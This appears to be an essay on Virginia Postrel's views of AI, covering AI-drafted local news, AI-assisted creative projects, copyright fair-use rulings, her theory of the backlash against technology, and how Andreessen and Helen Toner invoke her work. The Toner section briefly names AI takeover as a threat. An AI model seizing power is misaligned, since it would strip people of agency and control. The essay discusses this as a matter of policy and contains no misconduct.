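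The *East Bay Times* has one civic reporter for 450 elected officials, according to Langer in *Jonathan Bash wants to bring back civic reporting to news deserts*, which shows the need for more civic reporting. Locunity gives its software the speakers' names and some background before each meeting, and the software then drafts a report from the video. The software misattributes about one quotation in ten, so a human editor checks names, quotes and numbers. One local publisher, Coastside News, prints the reports in a section clearly labelled as AI-generated. Of several dozen reports, one was substantively wrong, with an arithmetic mistake and a misidentified speaker.

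The business has not developed quite as Postrel described. She was right that people with a stake in the decisions would pay, but Langer found that most of the paying customers so far were advocacy groups, which want to influence councils. In its entry in CalNonprofits' *Locunity*, the company offers "real-time intelligence" for advocacy and government relations. Langer mentions no new human reporter. Newsrooms in the area Locunity serves can use the platform free.

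Other local ventures show how much depends on the people running them. CJR's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025) describes a "surprisingly well-received" experiment in Maine that two friends started because they could not keep up with their town's meetings. By contrast, Local News Industry Pulse summarizes a Nieman Lab investigation of one person's network of AI-generated newsletters for 355 towns and cities. The same avatars give testimonials in dozens of places, so the network fits Postrel's definition of slop well, which includes inauthenticity.

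Her second example is Daniel Golliher, who writes about New York City and built a simulator of its Rent Guidelines Board. The board generally has to set one rate of increase for all rent-regulated flats, whatever kind of building they are in. Users choose increases for regulated and market-rate flats and see the effect on buildings with different mixtures of the two. They can see, for instance, that freezing regulated rents pushes costs onto the other tenants, more in some buildings than in others. Golliher needed only V0, an AI tool that writes web applications, and his own knowledge of the rules. Users without that knowledge, however, cannot easily tell whether the simulator's assumptions are sound.

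Two historians' later experiences partly support Postrel. In *Bottlenecks, Side Quests, and the Calculus of Historical Research*, Blevins describes using AI coding agents to turn tables of mail delivery times, which had sat on a laptop for fourteen years, into an interactive website. The work took about half a dozen sessions of an hour or two each. Heppler (2026) went further in *Vibing Digital History*, asking Claude to find data on land covered by a 1937 farm tenancy law and map it unaided. Claude took fifteen minutes to do a job that would have taken Heppler at least half a day.

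Claude did everything for Heppler's map except choose the subject, which complicates the claim that neither humans nor AI can do such work alone. Heppler still thinks generative AI is "really bad at doing history" but values it for helping historians do good history. Deep knowledge may now matter less for building such a map than for deciding which map is worth making and judging whether it is accurate.

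In the third example, a comic one, Greg Beato invented the Bro-Botz, two advanced humanoid robots called ChadGPT and Joe Brogan who have no interest in superintelligence and want to make viral dance videos. He used Suno for the music, ChatGPT for still images and Google's Veo to animate them in eight-second clips, which he edited together in Adobe Premiere. He had never used Premiere, so he asked ChatGPT and Gemini how it worked. After a week he thought he had learned enough to make "a higher quality of slop" next time.

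### Whether AI can play

While discussing these videos, Postrel and Beato concluded that a rap battle is harder for computers than chess or Go. Computers can win at those games, which are hard but have precise rules and a finite number of positions. Rappers keep altering words and playing with their meanings. AIs "may never be able to master the form", Postrel writes, and she ends the essay more firmly: "AIs can't play. But they can help us play." Beato was more cautious and said only that AI had not "so far at least" produced reliably compelling new language.

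The contrast with board games is useful, but the important difference is that games have clear results, not that they have a finite number of positions. Go has far more positions than any computer could list, but because every game has a clear result, a program can play against itself millions of times and learn from its wins and losses. Whether a punchline works depends on an audience rather than a rule, and the audience will not laugh as hard the second time. This makes wit difficult to train, though developers can still collect people's ratings of jokes and train a model on those. The difference explains why computers might master Go long before rap, but it is no reason to think they will never master rap.

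Postrel's evidence is how Beato wrote his lyrics, but the two describe this differently. Beato said in a LinkedIn post that "Claude and I wrote the lyrics." After speaking to him, Postrel reported that he had written them himself, with occasional help finding robot-related words such as "actuator" and checking technical details. Her account may be more exact because she asked him about it, but she says it confirmed what she had suspected. Either way, one writer's working habits show little about what AI can do. A proper test would have listeners judge lines without knowing who or what wrote them.

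The critic Adam Kirsch gives a better reason for doubt in a June 2026 article in *The Atlantic*, which Currier (2026) quotes. Kirsch argues that people can use language in new ways because they can draw on their experience of reality, which is more fundamental than language. He concludes that AI writing "never challenges the way we think or see", even when someone asks it to. But his argument is about where originality comes from, and a listener may laugh at a pun without caring about its source.

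*what is a human book* (Angus, 2026) mentions several scandals in which writers duped literary journals with work they had produced using generative AI. These cases suggest that such writing can pass as literature with people who read a great deal of it. They do not show that the work was good or how much of it the human had written. They count against a confident claim that AI cannot write fiction, but they are not evidence about jokes, so they do not undermine Beato's cautious remark about wordplay.

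Postrel may also mean play as something people do for pleasure. Beato took up the Bro-Botz partly as "a fun diversion", and comparing human jokes with machine jokes would not settle whether a model can do something for fun.

Postrel's claim that AI can help people play has better support, at least in Beato's case, but whether it does depends on how they use the tools. Sloan quotes the researcher Max Kreminski on writing tools that let people produce a lot of text without making many creative decisions, so that the result is "sparse in expressive intent". Beato avoided this because he had invented the characters and spent a week deciding what to do with the clips. Somebody who types one prompt and posts the result makes very few decisions, and so does little playing.

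### An argument about copyright

Postrel ended the essay by recommending an article by two other writers about whether AI companies may train their models on copyrighted books. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and one factor courts consider is whether the copying harms the market for the original. Two federal judges have disagreed about how this applies to AI. According to Transformer's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write could produce an explosion of books. Vince Chhabria, who ruled for Meta in June 2025, rejected that comparison.

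Chhabria was willing to consider market dilution, the idea that large numbers of AI-generated works could hurt the authors whose books helped train the model. *Training on Trial* (2026) explains that the judges also differed over pirated books. Alsup found that Anthropic infringed copyright by using them, which led to one of the largest copyright settlements in American history. Chhabria did not treat the source of the books as decisive.

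In *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and 'Market Floods'*, Slater and Sinnreich (2025) doubt that a flood of AI-generated work would justify more copyright protection. If AI produces only slop, they argue, human writing will become comparatively rare and so more valuable. If artists use AI to add new ideas to the culture, they are doing what copyright is meant to encourage, and older works may have to compete with theirs. Postrel thought the passage worth quoting but did not comment on it, so it may not reflect her own position.

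The argument doesn't address AI writing that is neither slop nor original, such as a competent article that replaces a human one and adds nothing new, though Postrel expects there to be a great deal of it. Rarity also helps human authors only if readers can find their books and recognize them as human work. In her post about the fake emails, Postrel wrote that the biggest problem for almost all authors is making potential readers aware that a book exists. A flood of slop would make that harder, even for good books.

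Postrel has been more explicit about old books. In January 2026 she recommended an article by Eric Harbeson of the Authors Alliance, which she thought made "a compelling case" for requiring a $100 fee and a renewal application for the last 20 years of a copyright term. Very few authors applied for extensions when the law required such fees, so most old works would probably enter the public domain much sooner under this proposal. It would not settle whether companies may train AI models on recent books.

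## AI regulation, fear of technology and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Postrel has backed a specific reform of copyright but has said very little about how governments should regulate AI. She has written much more about why people turn against technology in general. Two people on opposite sides of the argument over AI safety have drawn on her. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named her as an inspiration for a manifesto that condemned any slowing of AI. The policy researcher Helen Toner used her book *The Future and Its Enemies* to look for ways to make AI safe without central control.

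### The Dean Ball interview

On September 25, 2024, Postrel launched her own podcast with the episode *Dean Ball on AI regulation, "hard tech," and the philosophy of Michael Oakeshott*. Ball was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. That week California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Ball had opposed the bill from the start in an article called "California's Effort to Strangle AI". He argued that it would subject all AI development to the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that a technology is safe before they may use it.

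In her introduction, Postrel called Ball's newsletter "excellent" and the conversation "wide-ranging". Her show notes link to his article and to the bill, but she doesn't give her own opinion of the bill in either the notes or the introduction. The notes include a remark from the opening of Ball's article that "many, myself included" like the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, for supporting new housing. "Myself" refers to Ball, though Postrel might well agree.

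Newsom vetoed the bill within days, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed on a Lawfare podcast. Ball's position has since changed, so attributing his views to Postrel would require specifying the year. National Affairs' *How to Worry, Not Panic, about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an interview with him from that April, recommends that regulators start with the tools they already have. But in 2025 he supported SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, because new "reasoning models" had impressed him, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin.

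Postrel has not stated a position elsewhere either. She did not discuss AI rules or the danger of an AI catastrophe in her interviews with Lindsey (*Rethinking our vision for the future, with Virginia Postrel*, 2024) and Geoff Kabaservice (*The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel*, 2025), or when she talked to Lindsey again in August 2026. No post in her newsletter from April 2025 to February 2026 has either subject in its title.

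Her general remarks about regulation suggest an attitude but not a policy. In *Can Liberalism Make Peace Between the Future and Its Enemies?*, a 2022 interview with Aaron Ross Powell, she said that technocracy, in which governments prohibit dangerous things and subsidize good ones, strikes many people as common sense. She prefers a few simple, lasting rules that let people make more specific rules for themselves and leave arrangements that do not suit them. She also said that dynamism does not treat all change as good. Some experiments fail, so people need criticism and competition. She told Kabaservice that she is not an anarchist and does not think the state is the enemy. Someone could accept all of this and support or oppose a law that makes AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities.

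### How the future lost its glamour

Postrel's account of hostility to technology starts with people's longing for it, which she explains with her theory of glamour. In a passage from her book that she reprinted in January 2026, she writes that glamour begins with a stylized image that obscures some details and heightens others. The image is "not entirely false", and it works only on an audience ready to respond to it. Inventing things can be glamorous in this sense. She told Hersey that people who dream of having a start-up have a picture in mind that "omits the tedium".

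Postrel used the theory in a 2024 conversation with Lindsey to explain why the future looked attractive in the mid-twentieth century. Ordinary people on farms and in crowded cities longed for modern conveniences and an escape from drudgery. Planners wanted clean, orderly cities that they could design from scratch. Nerds, among whom she counts her childhood self, wanted exploration and saw astronauts and scientists the way earlier generations had seen pioneers.

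By the late 1960s, many young Americans had grown up with the conveniences their parents had longed for and took them for granted. Postrel's favourite example is a scene from *The Graduate* (1967) in which a family friend advises Dustin Hoffman's character to go into plastics. The older man finds plastics modern and exciting, while the graduate associates them with corporate drudgery and fakery.

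Meanwhile, the planners had built some of what they imagined. Visitors to the Futurama exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair looked down on a model city as if from an aeroplane. Under urban renewal, officials seized real neighbourhoods, bulldozed them and put up towers and civic plazas, which people had to experience from the street. The socialist sociologist Herbert Gans and the libertarian Martin Anderson both objected. Their side largely won. Cities stopped bulldozing, but they also added hearings, vetoes and environmental reviews that made it hard to build anything at all. Postrel also cites the Vietnam War, which she calls "a major technocratic enterprise".

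This explains hostility to planners better than hostility to machines, as Postrel partly acknowledges. She points out that Steve Jobs came out of the counterculture and that personal computing appealed to people who disliked bigness and control. Postrel has not extended the comparison to AI, but AI could provoke either attraction or hostility, since a chatbot is a personal tool that comes from a very large company.

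She also warns against nostalgia for a time when everyone supposedly loved science. 1950s films included plenty of stories about science gone wrong, such as *Them!*, which featured giant ants. She recalls a study, co-written by the anthropologist Margaret Mead, in which Americans said science was important but they would not want to be a scientist or marry one.

### Immigration and the year 1970

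Lindsey uses the term "anti-Promethean backlash", after Prometheus, the Greek Titan who stole fire for humanity, for the turn against technologies that extend human mastery over the physical world. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, asked Postrel why the backlash happened around 1970, even though earlier periods of progress had made people demand more. She answered in *Why the Anti-Promethean Backlash?* (2025).

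Lindsey had suggested that as Americans became more secure, they cared more about self-expression and had more to lose. Postrel doubted both explanations. She argued that people still cared about physical security, since a heightened concern for safety was one of the main causes of the backlash. She found the evidence unclear on whether richer people fear losses more. She also thought neither explained why the backlash came in 1970 rather than 1950.

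She then compared the United States with Victorian Britain, where writers such as John Ruskin and William Morris deplored modern industry and idealized the Middle Ages. They had a lasting influence on architecture and design but little immediate effect on industry. Postrel argues that while so many people were poor, the important political debates were about how to share what the factories produced. Americans of the time had even less of an intellectual backlash, and she wondered what made their country different.

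Postrel hypothesizes that generations of Americans became complacent because they grew up with few immigrants their own age. The United States shut off most immigration in 1924, which affected Americans born from the late 1920s onward. She thinks that people who move to a country for another chance renew its ambition. She later found what she called "remarkably congruent statistics". In 1970, the year of the first Earth Day, immigrants made up the smallest share of the population on record, and their number was the lowest in a century. Americans were also moving less within the country. The migration of black southerners to other regions was ending, and migration to California from other states had fallen since its peak in the late 1950s.

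Two things happening in the same year in one country is weak evidence that one caused the other. Postrel herself had cited the Vietnam War and the reaction to urban renewal, which fit the date equally well. Her hypothesis is about childhood experience, so a better test, which she doesn't offer, would compare Americans of the same age who grew up around many immigrants with those who grew up around few.

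Her California example even suggests the opposite. She calls the state "arguably the vanguard" of the backlash, but a Californian who was twenty in 1970 had been a child there when migration from other states peaked. If ambitious newcomers protect a place from complacency, young Californians should have been among the last to turn against growth. Postrel also writes that when people began moving to the state in large numbers again in the 1980s, residents started a movement to restrict building. Perhaps a complacent generation was defending what it had. But if too few newcomers can cause a backlash and a new wave of them can intensify it, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

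Postrel does not claim to have proved this, and she calls her impression that the progress movement is full of children of immigrants "unscientific". In August 2026 she told Lindsey that today's hostility to immigrants might lead to another such backlash in fifty years, but added, "Who knows?"

### Why Americans fear AI

Postrel did not connect her immigration hypothesis with AI when she proposed it, and it does not easily explain current attitudes toward AI. Large-scale immigration resumed after 1965, so many younger Americans grew up with immigrant classmates, yet Lindsey still asked her about the country's "inordinate pessimism about AI".

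The other reasons she gave him were the fear of losing an income, political polarization, an ageing society and a general feeling of being out of control. She compared worried workers with the original Luddites, weavers who had prospered when machines made thread plentiful but rioted when power looms threatened their jobs. As she had told Powell in 2022, they were not ideologues, and losing a job could mean that their children starved. She did not know what she would have prescribed at the time except to let the looms go ahead, but said that a richer society can use redistribution to ease such transitions. Although she was discussing looms, this view is more definite than any she has given on AI policy.

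Postrel also blames the state of journalism, which she says has been in a depression for at least 25 years. Many reporters covering AI have lost jobs because of the internet or watched friends lose theirs, and she compared their experience to that of steelworkers in the 1980s. She thinks this influences the news. She cited no study of the coverage. The same experience might also make reporters better judges of how a new technology can affect an occupation.

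Her last reason is a comparison with China, where she thinks people are more hopeful about AI. "If we'd had AI in 1970 or 1968", she said, Americans would have seen it in the light of postwar growth. But in her account of the backlash, those were the years when young Americans who had grown up with that growth turned against technology. The two claims can both be true if attitudes depend on whether people remember being worse off, as many older Americans did in 1970 but their children did not. Postrel made a similar point about vaccines in 2024, when she told Lindsey that people welcomed the polio vaccine because they could see polio disappear. If so, Chinese enthusiasm may fade as fewer people remember poverty.

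### Andreessen's patron saints

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on October 16, 2023. He argues that technology and markets can solve every material problem. He writes that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". He also describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology under names including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

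Instead of notes, Andreessen ends the manifesto with a list of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", which includes Virginia Postrel. The list also includes the economist Friedrich Hayek, Ayn Rand's fictional hero John Galt and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the founder of Italian Futurism. Postrel's inclusion makes sense because Andreessen, like her, follows Hayek in arguing that the knowledge an economy needs is spread among many people and no planner can collect it. But he also calls for "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", whereas Postrel's dynamism does not set a course in advance.

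Postrel shared the Techno-Optimist Manifesto on Substack and later published a short follow-up, which PRINT ran as *the future two perspectives*. She called manifestos "an inherently unintellectual genre—more vigorous than rigorous" and wrote that, like glamour, they inspire people partly by leaving out details and difficulties. She said she had considered objecting to Marinetti when she shared the piece. His manifesto called for war for its own sake and for the destruction of museums, which house the things she loves best in the world.

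Andreessen's manifesto lists Marinetti and also paraphrases him, without naming him, in a passage that says technology must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". Postrel's objection also reflects a difference between dynamism and the modernist wish to start again from nothing. She told Kabaservice in 2025 that people want a future that preserves what they like about the past. Her example was Maya women in Guatemala, who combine factory-made and handwoven clothes and still keep a distinctively Maya style.

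Postrel linked to an essay by Jason Kuznicki, editor in chief of the policy group TechFreedom, titled "The Future's Going to Break Your Heart", and called it a "thoughtful response". In Powell's summary, Kuznicki argues that nobody can plan, dictate or demand the future in advance, because it emerges from bargaining among everyone with a stake in it. This leaves room for people who dislike a technology to help shape it, whereas Andreessen treats many of their ideas as the enemy. It is also closer to Postrel's view that criticism helps people improve on what they have.

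Postrel limited her criticism to manifestos in general and one of Andreessen's influences. She did not criticize what he wrote about AI or comment on her own inclusion in his list of "patron saints". Her comparison with glamour could have led to the more pointed criticism that Andreessen counts the people who would die because AI came too late but not those a dangerous system might kill, though a decision about how fast to develop AI has to consider both. She did not make this argument, so the follow-up does not show whether she agreed with him about AI.

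When Kabaservice asked how her dynamism differed from that of Andreessen and the "tech right", Postrel said that Andreessen Horowitz's phrase "American dynamism" refers to technology for national security and law enforcement. She distinguished this meaning from her own without attacking it. She called these services essential and thought the government should buy its technology more flexibly. She was also even-handed about manifestos, telling Kabaservice that they are "not especially deep" while discussing *Abundance*, by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, whom she considers allies.

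### Toner's dynamist case for AI safety

Helen Toner was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. In May 2025 she published *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, which she titled "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI" in her newsletter. She had read Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* on the recommendation of Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on AI policy.

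Toner thought critics were wrong to call the AI safety community hostile to technology or afraid of risk. The people she knew were early adopters who liked bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. She thought stasism better described what annoyed the critics. Her most extreme example is a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Bostrom argues that if the urn contains a black ball, an invention that would destroy civilization, people would need constant worldwide surveillance for protection. Toner saw milder forms of the same tendency in the hope that only one or a few projects would lead in AI, and in a short-lived push in 2023 to license the training of the most advanced models. She helped run workshops on licensing that August, which concluded that it was not feasible at the time.

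She expected AI safety advocates to reply that dynamism is no help if everyone is dead or powerless. Toner agrees, so she counts both an AI takeover and people using AI to seize power as threats to dynamism. A government that prevented an AI takeover by concentrating power in a few hands would also have failed.

Toner's argument depends on making human agency part of what dynamism means, though she acknowledges that Postrel does not write about agency directly. The addition matters because Postrel told Kabaservice that dynamism is a form of liberalism that puts learning ahead of justice or freedom. Taken literally, that might allow an economy in which machines learned and invented while people had no say. Postrel presumably means learning by people, but had little reason to spell that out in 1998. Toner associates dynamism without human agency with effective accelerationism, a movement whose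 pseudonymous co-founder, Beff Jezos, Andreessen lists among his patron saints.

Toner then takes five features of good rules from Postrel's book. Such rules let people act on their own knowledge and apply to simple units that people can combine in many ways. They also make lasting commitments possible, protect criticism and competition, and provide a framework in which people can set up competing, more specific rules. Toner thinks several AI policies fit these features. Transparency and whistleblower protections give outsiders information they can use and criticize. Independent auditors help companies make credible promises. Open models, which anyone can download, let many more people test and study AI.

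The match is closest on transparency, because a law that makes companies publish their safety tests can still leave them free to invent better ones. Colbert's orders to French dyers did not allow that kind of improvement. Open models are harder to fit, because Toner also wants "some precautionary friction" before a company openly releases its most advanced model. Somebody has to decide how much friction is enough, and a company cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Toner calls this a narrow exception, but it covers the models that people on both sides care about most.

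Postrel did not devote a newsletter post to Toner's *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI* in the nine months after it appeared, and she did not mention it to Kabaservice that July or to Lindsey in 2026. She has neither endorsed nor disputed Toner's application of dynamism to AI safety. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has recorded the essay for its students.

Toner admits she does not really have solutions, and she thinks humanity is probably doomed if black balls exist. But she suspects that many dangerous inventions are grey, meaning that the harm they do depends partly on how society handles them. Her case for decentralized AI policy relies heavily on this, because people can learn from the damage a grey ball does and adjust, but they would not survive a black one.
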